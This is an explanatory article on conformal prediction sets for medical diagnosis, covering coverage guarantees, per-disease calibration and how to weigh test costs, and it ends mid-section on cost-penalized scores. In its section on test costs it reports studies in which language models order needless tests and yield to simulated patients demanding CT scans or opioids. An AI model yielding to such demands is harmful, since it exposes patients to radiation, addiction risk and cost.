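# Prediction sets for medical diagnosis: balancing coverage against the cost and burden of tests

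## What a diagnostic prediction set is and what it guarantees

A diagnostic prediction set is a list of candidate diagnoses for one patient, with a stated probability, such as 90%, that the list includes the true condition. A model first estimates the probability of each disease from what the clinic already knows about the patient. A statistical method called conformal prediction then determines which of those diseases go on the list. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) trace the method to Alexander Gammerman and Vladimir Vovk's research group in the 1990s.

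The coverage of a prediction set is the probability that its list of diagnoses contains the true one. Whoever sets up the system picks a miss rate, alpha, which is the permitted probability of leaving the true diagnosis out. The coverage target is 1 minus alpha, so an alpha of 0.10 means a target of 90%.

A prediction set resembles the differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions that doctors have long used. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015), a US expert report, describes a working diagnosis as either a single condition or a differential diagnosis, which clinicians refine as information comes in. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) recommend prediction sets to doctors partly because of this resemblance in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*. In their example, a model given a photograph of a skin lesion assigns basal cell carcinoma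 a probability of 0.51. At an alpha of 0.10, the prediction set might contain that diagnosis, squamous cell carcinoma (0.27) and seborrheic keratosis (0.13), a harmless growth.

A diagnostic prediction set is a list of possible diagnoses, like a clinician's differential diagnosis, but with a stated rate, here 90%, at which such lists include the true diagnosis. A clinician's own list has no stated rate, and intuition is a doubtful substitute. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary-care practitioners, who overestimated the probability of common diagnoses both before and after testing. The survey covered single diagnoses, so it is only indirect evidence of how complete a clinician's list is.

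A higher stated probability generally requires a longer list. Bellotti and Zhao imagine a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. An ordinary classifier returns only B. A conformal predictor with a 95% target might return B and D, and the doctor can then order tests to tell the two apart. With a 100% target, the list contains all four diseases and gives the doctor no new information.

### How split conformal prediction builds the set

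Most practical systems use split conformal prediction, which splits past patients into two groups. One group trains the model, and the other, the calibration set, determines the cut-off for the list. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Train the model and then leave it alone. For any patient it must output an estimated probability for every diagnosis on a fixed master list.
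2. Collect $n$ calibration patients, whose diagnoses are known and whom the model never saw in training.
3. Give each of them a nonconformity score, a number that is higher when a diagnosis fits the patient worse. The simplest choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the diagnosis the patient really had. If the model gave the true disease 0.70, the score is 0.30. If it gave the true disease 0.05, the score is 0.95.
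4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. This is the cut-off.
5. For a new patient, compute the same score for every diagnosis on the master list, and keep each one whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose there are 99 calibration patients and alpha is 0.10. The cut-off is then the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. If that score is 0.85, a diagnosis stays on the list when 1 minus its probability is at most 0.85, which means its probability is at least 0.15.

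A patient arrives with chest pain. The model has the patient's history, an electrocardiogram and a first blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. It returns the probabilities below.

| Candidate diagnosis | Estimated probability | Score | On the list? | A test it would invite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.42 | 0.58 | Yes | Repeat troponin, perhaps coronary angiography |
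| Acid reflux | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes | Endoscopy |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.17 | 0.83 | Yes | CT scan of the lung arteries |
| Pericarditis | 0.09 | 0.91 | No | Echocardiogram |
| Aortic dissection | 0.04 | 0.96 | No | CT scan of the aorta |
| Muscular pain | 0.03 | 0.97 | No | None |

The list has three entries, and aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery that can kill within hours, is not among them. The calculation is correct, but the score uses only the model's probability and does not include how dangerous a disease is.

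The cut-off depends heavily on the model. A sharper model might have produced a 90th smallest score of 0.40, and the list would then include only diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.60, so it could never contain more than one. A poor model might have produced 0.97, and all six candidates would have stayed. The coverage guarantee is the same for all three models. Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the sets depends on the score.

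### Tests already done and tests still to do

The model's input includes tests already done, namely the electrocardiogram and the first troponin result. They shaped the six probabilities, and the clinic has already paid for them. The last column shows tests that nobody has done yet, which are included because a candidate diagnosis on the list is a reason to test for it.

The second role makes a long list burdensome. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño et al., 2024) uses the motivating example of a health worker who must reach a diagnosis through a set of tests, each with a penalty for its cost, the patient's discomfort and the complexity of the procedure. Under these penalties, two lists of three diagnoses with the same coverage can differ greatly in the burden of the tests they require.

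Once a patient has had a test, the result becomes part of the model's input. If the lung scan comes back clear, for example, the model revises its probabilities and the system computes a new list. The calibration patients' scores must therefore be based on the information available at the same point in the work-up. A cut-off from patients whose records already included a scan is too optimistic for a patient who has had only a blood test, because the calibration patients were easier to diagnose.

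### Why the coverage holds

The guarantee rests on a counting argument. The new chest-pain patient's true diagnosis has a score, even though the diagnosis is not yet known. Together with the scores of the 99 calibration patients, that makes 100 scores. If the new patient could equally well have been any one of the 100 patients, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 100th. Ignoring ties, the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is exactly 90%.

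The cut-off is the 90th smallest calibration score. If the new score ranks from 1st to 90th, at most 89 calibration scores are smaller, so it does not exceed the cut-off and the true diagnosis stays on the list. If it ranks 91st or higher, at least 90 calibration scores are smaller, and the diagnosis is left off. The true diagnosis is therefore on the list with probability 90%. The method works without identifying the true diagnosis in advance, because it scores every candidate and applies the same cut-off to each.

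The counting also explains the odd $n+1$ in step 4. Ninety per cent of 99 is 89.1, and a designer who rounded that to the 89th smallest score would get coverage of 89%. For any number of calibration patients the result is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{true diagnosis in the set}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit needs scores without ties. With 500 calibration patients, coverage overshoots the target by at most 0.2 percentage points.

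The argument doesn't assume that the model is accurate or that diseases and symptoms are related in any particular way. It does require calibration patients the model wasn't trained on. A model tends to overfit the patients it was trained on, so their scores would be too low, and so would a cut-off based on them.

The other requirement, behind the "equally well have been any one" step, is exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence of cases as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, and so do patients picked at random without replacement from a fixed register.

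The assumption that new patients are like the calibration patients can easily fail in real clinics. Bellotti and Zhao describe two ways new cases can differ from the data behind a model. The developers may have collected their data from a different population (selection bias), or the population may have changed since (population drift). A hospital that calibrates on referred patients and then uses the system in its walk-in clinic has the first problem. The counting argument no longer guarantees 90% coverage in that clinic, however many calibration patients the hospital had.

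### The adaptive score

When the score is 1 minus the probability, the same probability threshold applies to every patient. In the example the threshold was 0.15, so a patient for whom the model gives ten diseases a probability of 0.10 each gets an empty list, even though the model is least certain about this patient. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, object to the single threshold because it treats easy and hard cases alike, so coverage can be poor for the hard ones even if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

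Their alternative starts from what one would do with perfect probabilities, which is to rank the diagnoses from most to least likely and include them in order until their probabilities add up to the target. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a target of 90%, the set would contain the first two. Real estimates are imperfect, so stopping at 0.90 would not guarantee 90% coverage, and the stopping point has to come from calibration. The score of a diagnosis, called the adaptive score, becomes its own probability plus those of all diagnoses ranked above it. Steps 4 and 5 stay the same. The method is called adaptive prediction sets.

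For the chest-pain patient, the running totals are 0.42, 0.67, 0.84, 0.93, 0.97 and 1.00. Suppose calibration with the new score gives a cut-off of 0.95. The list then includes acute coronary syndrome, reflux, pulmonary embolism and pericarditis, but whether it also includes aortic dissection depends on the convention used. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues keep the diagnoses whose running total is at most the cut-off, which excludes dissection at 0.97. Angelopoulos and Bates add diagnoses until the total reaches the cut-off, which happens when dissection is added. Romano and colleagues randomize the last inclusion to hit the coverage target exactly, and would drop dissection here with probability (0.97 − 0.95)/0.04, or one half.

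That coin toss would be hard to explain to a patient, and Angelopoulos and Bates note that practitioners usually omit the randomization. Without it, the sets are slightly larger than necessary.

The adaptive score generally produces longer lists but more even coverage. Romano and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated data with ten classes and an alpha of 0.10, and in one condition gave both the true probabilities. In the slice of cases with the worst coverage, they estimated coverage of about 90% for the running total and significantly less for the single threshold. The running total's sets were slightly larger. Later methods that take test costs into account often start from this running total and modify it. For instance, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues add a second running total, of costs.

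### Scores from a language model

Conformal prediction can use scores from any source, including a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The procedure requires a fixed list of diagnoses and a number for each one. It can't use a reply that the pain "could be cardiac, or possibly reflux", because that reply contains no scores to sort.

Multiple-choice medical questions already include the list of possible answers, and much of the research uses them. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) had models answer with a single token, the letter of the chosen option, and recorded the logit for each option's letter. Logits are the raw numbers that a model computes for each possible next token. The study converted them into both kinds of score described above, set alpha to 0.10, and used 30% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing. For OpenAI's closed GPT models, it used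 the token probabilities available through the company's programming interface. When a model provides no such numbers, researchers can use repeated answers instead. *Mind the Gap* (2025) asked the same clinical question many times, recorded which option the model picked each time, and built prediction sets from those samples.

Patients do not come with four answer options as exam questions do, so a clinical system has to supply its own list of candidates. *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* used the codes of the International Classification of Diseases as its list, and returned a set of codes for each certificate that a human coder could refine. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) is closer to a consultation, because it gave models a list of candidate diagnoses and measured the probability of each, normalized across the list, as evidence came in. It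 did not build conformal sets, but its probabilities have the form that step 1 requires. Good coverage on exam questions is not evidence of good coverage on a ward, because exam questions and patients are not exchangeable.

### An average over patients

The guarantee so far concerns overall coverage (called marginal coverage in the technical papers), which is the probability that the set contains the true diagnosis, averaged over all patients. This probability is also averaged over the possible calibration sets, so a particular hospital's coverage will be somewhat above or below the target.

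The 90% guarantee applies to the long run of patients who pass through the system, some easy to diagnose and some very hard, and not to any individual patient. Lu and colleagues reflect this when they write that their skin-lesion set will contain the true class "on average 90% of the time". Bellotti and Zhao are less careful in their own example, where they gloss the set of B and D as meaning that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". The mathematics does not support that reading. For the chest-pain patient and the first, three-item list, the model's own probabilities add up to 0.84, which is an estimate about this patient with no guarantee behind it.

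No method can close the gap without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider procedures that guarantee 90% coverage for every possible patient description, whatever the true distribution of disease. They prove that if the descriptions include a continuous measurement, such a procedure must put every diagnosis on every patient's list with probability at least 90%, which makes the lists useless.

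A more modest demand is within reach, and for medicine it may be the more important one. Per-disease coverage, or class-conditional coverage in the papers, is coverage among the patients who have one particular disease:

$$P(\text{true diagnosis in the set} \mid \text{true diagnosis is } y).$$

Overall coverage is a poor guide to per-disease coverage. If ten of 1,000 patients with chest pain have aortic dissection, a system can leave dissection off the list for all ten and still reach 90% overall coverage, provided that it misses the correct diagnosis for no more than 90 of the other 990. Coverage for dissection is then zero. This is plausible because a model trained on few cases of a disease tends to give it a low probability, and therefore a high score. Among 99 calibration patients, only about one would have dissection, too few to raise the cut-off.

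*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* found this kind of gap in practice, for outcomes rather than diseases. A GPT model predicted early death from the notes of patients' first 24 hours in intensive care. Overall coverage exceeded the 90% target, but coverage among patients who survived fell notably short because the model was overconfident in some of its wrong predictions.

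The remedy is to calibrate each disease separately, by sorting the scores of the calibration patients who had that disease and using the resulting cut-off for that disease alone. The rank argument then applies within each group. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) classifies patients with Parkinson-like symptoms into three diagnostic categories. It uses 1 minus the probability as the score and calibrates a separate cut-off for each category.

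At an alpha of 0.10, separate calibration requires at least nine patients with each disease in the calibration set. With only eight, step 4 requires the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the only safe option is to put the disease on every patient's list. This could lead doctors to test every patient for a rare disease.

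## Choosing the coverage target and putting a cost on each test

The scores described so far use only the model's probabilities, so an expensive test counts the same as a cheap one. Studies of language models that write care plans give some idea of what happens when nobody assigns a cost to tests.

### Tests recommended without regard to cost

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave language models 200 de-identified notes from outpatient and emergency visits. Each model wrote a plan, which the researchers compared with the treating physician's documented plan. Separate language models extracted the orders from both plans and priced them at the 2026 rates of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), the tests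 and referrals of 20 general-purpose models cost $314 per visit on average, 3.2 times the physicians' $97. The cheapest model averaged $209, more than double the physicians' average.

The models' tests cost $176 a visit, against $71 for the physicians'. Much of the excess came from visits where the physician had ordered no test, which made up 66.5% of all visits. The models added tests at 45% to 79% of those visits, most often routine blood work such as a complete blood count or a metabolic panel. The full study covered 24 systems, and Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) reports that those built for medicine limited costs no better than the general chatbots. Telling the models to consider cost narrowed the gap with physicians but did not close it.

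Some of the excess was useful, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included orders the physician had omitted. The physicians also had the advantage of having seen the patient, while the models had only the note.

A study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, led by Dean Ariel of the Israeli health provider Clalit and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University, seems to suggest the opposite. According to the Hebrew-language report *מודלי שפה ממליצים רק לעתים רחוקות על בדיקות מיותרות* (בליזובסקי, 2026), the team wrote 225 short clinical scenarios based on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign that collects medical societies' advice on tests and treatments to avoid. In some scenarios the patient needed no intervention, and in matching versions the researchers added details that justified one, so they could count both kinds of error. Six commercial language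 models recommended needless care in 5.4% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6%.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Each *Annals* scenario centered on an intervention about which a medical society had already published advice. In the *NEJM AI* study, the models wrote open-ended plans, which gave them many chances to add something. If a model had an independent 5.4% chance of wrongly accepting each of ten needless tests, it would order at least one of them for 1 − 0.946¹⁰, or 43%, of patients. Real errors are not independent, but a low error rate per test can still produce a high rate of over-testing per visit. The studies also used different measures. Ariel and Laban's team counted departures from published advice, whereas Aran and colleagues compared costs with those of one physician's orders.

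The rates behind the 5.4% average also vary widely. Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, reports that the models recommended needless electrocardiograms in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and needless thyroid ultrasounds in 42.8% of cases with small nodules found by chance. Doctors also disagree on these topics. Laban warned that rates of needless testing ranged from below 10% to 80% across chatbots given identical cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found similar variation among models when it compared them with physicians on decisions about tests and referrals. The physicians stayed close to the ideal of little harm and little needless escalation, while the models often got worse after superficial changes to how the case was presented.

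The *Annals* study also did not include patients who insist on a test. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency visits with such patients, and the models agreed to 44.0% of requests for CT scans and 27.2% of requests for opioid prescriptions. Its proposed explanation is that the models give more weight to immediate harms than to delayed ones. The harm from a CT scan's radiation is delayed, which is a good reason to include it in a cost table.

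Penalizing tests can change which ones a model orders, but it may also worsen the model's diagnoses. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model with a penalty of 10 for ordering a complete blood count and penalties between 0 and 1 for all other tests. The share of cases in which the model ordered a complete blood count fell from 19.2% to 2.5%. Diagnostic performance fell by 2.2 points when all cases were weighted equally (from 84.1 to 81.9) and by 3.5 points when all diseases were weighted equally (from 81.3 to 77.8). The larger drop under equal disease weighting suggests that performance fell more on less common diseases.

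### What coverage target to choose

Machine-learning papers usually aim for 90% coverage, as Romano and colleagues and *Knowing When to Abstain* did. That target is a convention for comparing methods and isn't based on what patients or doctors would accept.

Emergency medicine has much stricter limits for its most dangerous diagnoses. In its 2018 policy on suspected acute coronary syndromes, the American College of Emergency Physicians assumed that most patients and clinicians would accept a missed-diagnosis rate of 1% to 2% for major cardiac events within 30 days. Researchers often quote a limit of about 1%, citing a survey of emergency clinicians by Martin Than and colleagues (2013). For pulmonary embolism, Jeffrey Kline and colleagues (2004) built a bedside rule for deciding which patients can go without testing, aiming for a probability of disease below 1.8% in that group.

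It is tempting to set these limits beside the 90% target and conclude that a 10% miss rate is five or ten times too high. The percentages have different denominators. A clinical limit is usually a failure rate, the share of patients who have the disease among those in whom the doctor has ruled it out. Per-disease coverage starts from the patients who have the disease. If $\pi$ is the share of all patients with the disease, $q$ the share whose list omits it, and $c$ its per-disease coverage, then

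$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\pi\,(1-c)}{q}.$$

The table applies a failure limit of 1% to 1,000 patients and three diseases of different frequency. The numbers of lists are invented.

| Patients with the disease | Lists that omit it | Misses allowed | Lowest per-disease coverage allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 500 | 5 | 98.3% |
| 100 | 700 | 7 | 93% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 0% |

For a common disease, a 1% failure limit requires coverage well above 90%. For a disease that affects one patient in ten, it requires about 90%. For a disease as rare as aortic dissection in the earlier example, a system can meet the limit without ever listing the disease. A failure limit set for one disease is therefore a poor target for another, and a rare, deadly disease also needs a minimum per-disease coverage. A committee of the International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis recognized part of this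 problem in 2017, when it proposed that the acceptable failure rate in studies of pulmonary embolism should depend on how common the disease is among the patients studied.

Clinical failure rates also describe the end of a work-up, after repeat tests and the doctor's own judgement, while a prediction set comes earlier. A doctor may think of dissection even if the set omits it. How often that happens has to be measured, and a designer who counts on it without evidence is choosing a laxer target than the number implies.

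A per-disease target protects each disease individually, which an overall target does not, but a strict one needs a lot of data. Calibrating a disease separately at miss rate $\alpha$ requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration patients with that disease, which is nine at a 90% target, 49 at 98% and 99 at 99%. With exactly 99 patients at a 99% target, the cut-off is the largest of their scores, so one very unusual patient can put the disease in almost everyone's prediction set.

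A higher target also means more tests. Suppose that raising overall coverage from 90% to 95% adds 0.8 diagnoses to the average list, and that each added diagnosis leads to a test with a total burden of $500. The change costs $400 per patient, or $400,000 per 1,000 patients, and prevents 50 misses, which comes to $8,000 per miss prevented. That would be a low price for catching a dissection but far too high for catching acid reflux.

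Turney argues in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* that nobody can rationally decide whether a test is worth its cost without knowing the cost of a wrong diagnosis. It makes sense to order every test with some predictive value if errors cost much more than tests, and to order none if errors cost much less.

### What goes into the cost table

Money is the easiest cost to assign to a test, though research systems do it with varying care. *MedAction* (2026), which trains language models to work through a diagnosis over several turns, takes its prices from the fee schedules of the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. It calls the results directional because prices vary between institutions, countries and insurers. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a language model translates each free-text request into a standard billing code, and the system looks up the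 code in a 2023 US price table. That worked for over 98% of tests, and a model estimated the rest. *GraphDx* (2026) asks a language model to act as a billing expert and guess every price. All three methods can show that one system spends more on tests than another, but when the prices are guessed, there is no way to tell a large error from a small one.

Even a correct fee applies only to a particular payer. A Medicare rate is what one public insurer pays, and an uninsured patient may get a very different bill. Overstating every fee by the same factor does no harm if a system only compares tests with one another, but the absolute amounts matter once the designer adds money to discomfort and risk.

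The other entries have no fee schedule. Discomfort includes pain, fasting, sedation and fear. Complication risk is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity. גואטה (2026), in *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*, reports Ariel's example of a patient with two weeks of abdominal pain who asks for a colonoscopy without medical grounds. The procedure involves anaesthesia and can injure the bowel. Time includes the patient's hours and the delay before a diagnosis. Procedural complexity includes specialist staff, equipment and perhaps a transfer to another hospital. A designer has to avoid counting complexity twice, because the fee for a complex procedure already covers much of it.

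Cost tables usually omit what happens after an accidental finding. Ariel's other example is an unnecessary MRI scan that shows a bulging spinal disc in someone without symptoms, which leads to worry and treatment. The scan is painless and safe, and most of its burden comes later.

A table with one entry per test also assumes that each test's cost never changes. Turney calls this a constant test cost and lists six ways in which real costs vary.

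| The cost depends on | Turney's example or description | Consequence for a cost table |
|---|---|---|
| Tests already chosen | Blood tests ordered together share the cost of drawing blood | The sum of single prices is too high |
| Earlier results | The price of a blood test depends on the patient's age | Some information has to come first |
| The true diagnosis | An exercise stress test can cause heart failure in a patient with heart disease | The cost is uncertain until the diagnosis is known |
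| Side effects | Some patients are allergic to the dye used in radiology | The entry needs an expected value |
| The individual patient | Idiosyncratic features of the case | One entry cannot fit everyone |
| Timing | The cost varies with when the test takes place | A night-time price may differ from a daytime one |

When diagnoses share a test, the set is harder to construct because the burden of a list is no longer a simple sum over its diagnoses. A test's burden can also depend on the true diagnosis, in which case the system has to use the model's probabilities to calculate the expected burden. Suppose an exercise test has a burden of 2 units for a patient with a healthy heart and 20 for one with acute coronary syndrome. For the chest-pain patient, whose probability of that syndrome is 0.42, the expected burden is 0.58 × 2 + 0.42 × 20, or about 9.6 units. For someone with a probability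 of 0.05, it is 2.9. The expected burden is about three times as high for the patient who seems to need the test more.

### Separate budgets for money and discomfort

Setting separate budgets for money and discomfort can avoid the need to compare them. Roy, Bhattacharya and Guin (2016), in *A Methodology for Customizing Clinical Tests for Esophageal Cancer*, tried this with the records of 3,689 patients from rural Maharashtra, India. Their model classified patients as suspected cancer or normal, using lifestyle and medical history along with up to 15 basic clinical tests. They gave each test a price in rupees and a discomfort score from 0 to 10. The totals for all 15 tests were 6,250 rupees and a discomfort score of 50.

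The researchers listed 12 combinations of tests that used as much of a 2,000-rupee budget as possible. For each combination, they adjusted the cut-off until the model missed no suspected cancer, then counted the healthy patients it flagged. The best combination cost 1,950 rupees. It included the free tests and those for blood sugar, diabetes, hypertension, reflux gastritis and vomiting of blood, but left out those for cardiac disease, asthma, tuberculosis and neck nodes.

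The discomfort budget of 10 limited how much discomfort a patient could remove from the full set of tests, not how much they could undergo. The best of 15 options was to drop only the cardiac test, which had a discomfort score of 10. The remaining tests would cost 4,250 rupees, more than twice the money budget. A patient who cared about money would therefore get very different tests from one who cared about comfort.

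The example is better as an illustration than as evidence. The researchers chose the discomfort scores themselves because they had no standard measures, and the scores rise almost in step with the prices. Every test costing 1,000 rupees or more scores 10. Price can be a poor guide to real discomfort, since an arterial blood sample is cheap but painful and an MRI scan is expensive but painless. The perfect detection rate also carries no guarantee for new patients, because Roy and colleagues set the cut-off on the same test data they used to report that rate. They had also copied the records of the suspected-cancer patients many times to balance the data, and copies of the same patient's record may have been in both the training and the test data.

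Separate budgets also have a practical drawback. They show which combinations of tests fit within the limits, but not whether an extra hour of waiting is worth a smaller risk. A prediction set that ranks diagnoses by cost needs a single cost for each test, so somebody has to decide how to weigh burdens such as waiting and risk against each other.

### Putting burdens on one scale

Researchers obtain exchange rates by asking people to make trade-offs. In a standard gamble, a person chooses between living in some state of health for certain and taking a treatment that brings either full health or death. The risk of death at which the person has no preference measures how bad the state is. In a time trade-off, the person gives up years of life instead of risking death. Both methods suit chronic illness better than a 20-minute test, because few people would accept any risk of death to avoid a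 needle. A waiting trade-off suits tests better. People say how long they would wait for the result of a painless test to avoid having an unpleasant one now.

A discrete choice experiment gives several exchange rates at once. Participants choose repeatedly between two imaginary tests that differ in price, pain, risk and duration, and a statistical model estimates how strongly each feature affects the choice. Suppose each dollar lowers a test's appeal by 0.002, a painful injection lowers it by 0.16, and an hour of the patient's time lowers it by 0.05. Dividing the last two numbers by 0.002 gives $80 for the injection and $25 for the hour. Poor people will pay less to avoid the same pain, so any method that prices burdens by willingness to pay can undervalue their discomfort.

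With those rates, the CT scan for the patient's possible pulmonary embolism converts as follows. The numbers are again invented.

| Burden | Calculation | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | From a fee schedule | 300 |
| Patient's time | 2 hours × $25 | 50 |
| Discomfort | One painful injection | 80 |
| Complications | 1 in 1,000 × $40,000 | 40 |
| Complexity outside the fee | Escort to the scanner | 30 |
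| **Per-test cost** | | **500** |

The total looks exact, but the $40,000 for a serious complication is a judgement. At $400,000, the per-test cost would be $860.

### The testing threshold

Knowing that a test costs $500 isn't enough to decide whether to order it. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the standard answer in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), which is to compare the harm of the test with the benefit its result could bring through treatment.

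Let $p$ be the probability of disease and $T$ the burden of the test. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit $B$, and treating one who does not causes a harm $H$. The test detects a share $s$ of the sick and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the healthy. If the doctor treats everyone with a positive result, testing is worth

$$p\,s\,B-(1-p)\,f\,H-T$$

compared with neither testing nor treating. Testing is worthwhile when this is above zero, which happens when the probability exceeds the testing threshold

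$$p^{*}=\frac{fH+T}{fH+sB}.$$

There is also an upper threshold, above which the disease is so likely that treating right away is better than testing first. Kline and colleagues used this approach to get their 1.8% for pulmonary embolism.

Suppose that treating a real embolism is worth $40,000, that needless treatment does $4,000 of harm through bleeding, and that the CT scan detects 90% of emboli and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. The testing threshold is then (200 + 500)/(200 + 36,000), or 1.9%, and the upper threshold is 42%. The chest-pain patient's probability of 17% falls between them, so the scan is worthwhile.

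Suppose the scan of the aorta also has a burden of $500, treating a dissection is worth $400,000, and treating a patient who doesn't have one does $20,000 of harm. If the scan detects 98% of dissections and wrongly flags 2% of healthy patients, it is worth doing when the probability of dissection is above 0.23%. The model gave this patient a probability of 4%, about 17 times that threshold, but the 90% list left dissection out because its cut-off was 15% for every disease. The list did include acid reflux, at 25%. If an endoscopy has a burden of $1,500 and the right treatment for reflux is worth $1,000, the endoscopy is not worth doing at any probability of reflux.

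When needless treatment does little harm, the threshold is roughly $T/(sB)$. The cost-ratio rule keeps a diagnosis when its probability divided by its test cost exceeds a calibrated cut-off, so in this case it resembles Pauker and Kassirer's rule with the same treatment benefit for every disease. Assuming equal benefit is a very bad approximation for reflux and dissection.

The threshold approach relies on the model's probabilities being accurate. If the model estimates a 0.1% chance of dissection when the true chance is 1%, the doctor will not scan for it, and nothing in the formula will reveal the error. The coverage guarantee does not depend on accurate probabilities, but it does not ensure that the tests are worth doing. A designer who wants both guaranteed coverage and worthwhile tests has to supply the values in the formula as well as the calibration patients.

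### One number for all patients

A single cost per test is an average that fits few patients. Contrast dye is riskier for someone with failing kidneys, and radiation matters more in pregnancy. Hourly workers lose wages for a day in hospital, while salaried workers don't. Some people would accept almost any test to be sure, and others would rather live with the doubt.

Suppose the lung scan has a burden of $200 for half the patients and $1,800 for the rest. With the other figures unchanged, their testing thresholds are 1.1% and 5.5%. Using the correct average burden of $1,000 for everyone sets a single threshold of 3.3%. A low-burden patient with a 2% probability of embolism then misses a worthwhile scan, while a high-burden patient with a 4% probability has a scan that does more harm than good.

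Turney suggests splitting a category into subgroups, such as young and elderly, as a partial remedy for error costs that vary between patients. Test costs could be handled the same way, for instance with separate entries for patients with kidney disease. Turney notes that such groups fit badly when the cost varies continuously.

Costs can also vary from patient to patient without breaking the coverage guarantee. The counting argument still holds when a score depends on anything in the patient's record, such as kidney function or a stated dislike of needles, as long as a rule fixed in advance turns that information into a cost and the system applies the same rule to the calibration patients. The clinic must therefore have recorded those preferences for past patients too, which few clinics do. If a doctor instead lowers the cost of a scan after seeing that the list omits a worrying diagnosis,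 the new list may well be better for that patient, but the 90% guarantee no longer applies to it.

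## Building the set when test costs add up

Once every test has a cost, a designer can look for the cheapest lists that still reach the coverage target. The problem is simplest when each candidate diagnosis has its own test, and that test costs the same whatever else is on the list. The burden of a list is then the sum of the individual costs:

$$\mathcal{L}(S)=\sum_{y\in S}\ell(y),$$

where $S$ is the list and $\ell(y)$ is the cost of the test for diagnosis $y$. A cost of this kind is additive, or separable in the language of the papers. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, developed two ways of building prediction sets for additive costs. One adds a cost penalty to the adaptive score, and the other divides each diagnosis's probability by its test cost. (They have separate methods for costs that don't add up, such as a charge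 for each category of disease on the list.)

We can compare the methods by hand using a small invented example. A clinic sees two equally common types of patient, its model's probabilities are exactly right, and the coverage target is 85%.

| Patient type | True diagnosis | Probability within the type | Share of all patients | Test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reflux | 0.70 | 35% | 1 |
| A | Pulmonary embolism | 0.20 | 10% | 5 |
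| A | Anxiety | 0.10 | 5% | 1 |
| B | Muscle strain | 0.80 | 40% | 1 |
| B | Anxiety | 0.15 | 7.5% | 1 |
| B | Pulmonary embolism | 0.05 | 2.5% | 5 |

A designer who ignores costs can use a single probability cut-off and lower it until coverage reaches 85%. Strain is added first and covers 40% of patients, reflux raises coverage to 75%, and embolism in type A patients raises it to 85%. Type A patients get the list {reflux, embolism}, at a cost of 6, and type B patients get {strain}, at a cost of 1. The mean cost is 3.5. Embolism affects 12.5% of all patients. The lists include it only for type A patients, who account for 10 of those 12.5 percentage points, so coverage for embolism is 80%.

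### Adding a cost penalty to the adaptive score

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues keep the adaptive score's running total of probabilities, $\rho(x,y)$, and add up the test costs in the same order to get a second total, $L(y)$. Their penalized score is

$$s_\lambda(x,y)=\rho(x,y)+\lambda\,L(y),$$

where $\lambda$ is a number that determines how heavily cost counts. For a type A patient, the running probabilities are 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00, and the running costs are 1, 6 and 7. With $\lambda=0.01$ the scores are 0.71, 0.96 and 1.07. Everything after that is ordinary split conformal prediction.

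The idea extends an earlier method for shortening lists, regularized adaptive prediction sets. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the earlier method's formula, which adds a fixed penalty for every place in the ranking beyond a chosen rank. If all tests cost the same and the penalty starts at the top of the ranking, the two methods give identical scores.

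A weakness of the penalized score is that a diagnosis can never get onto the list before a more probable one, because both running totals grow down the ranking. In the example, the system can't keep the cheap test for anxiety and skip the expensive one for embolism for type A patients, because embolism ranks higher. The embolism test also worsens anxiety's score, since anxiety's running cost of 7 includes the 5 for embolism.

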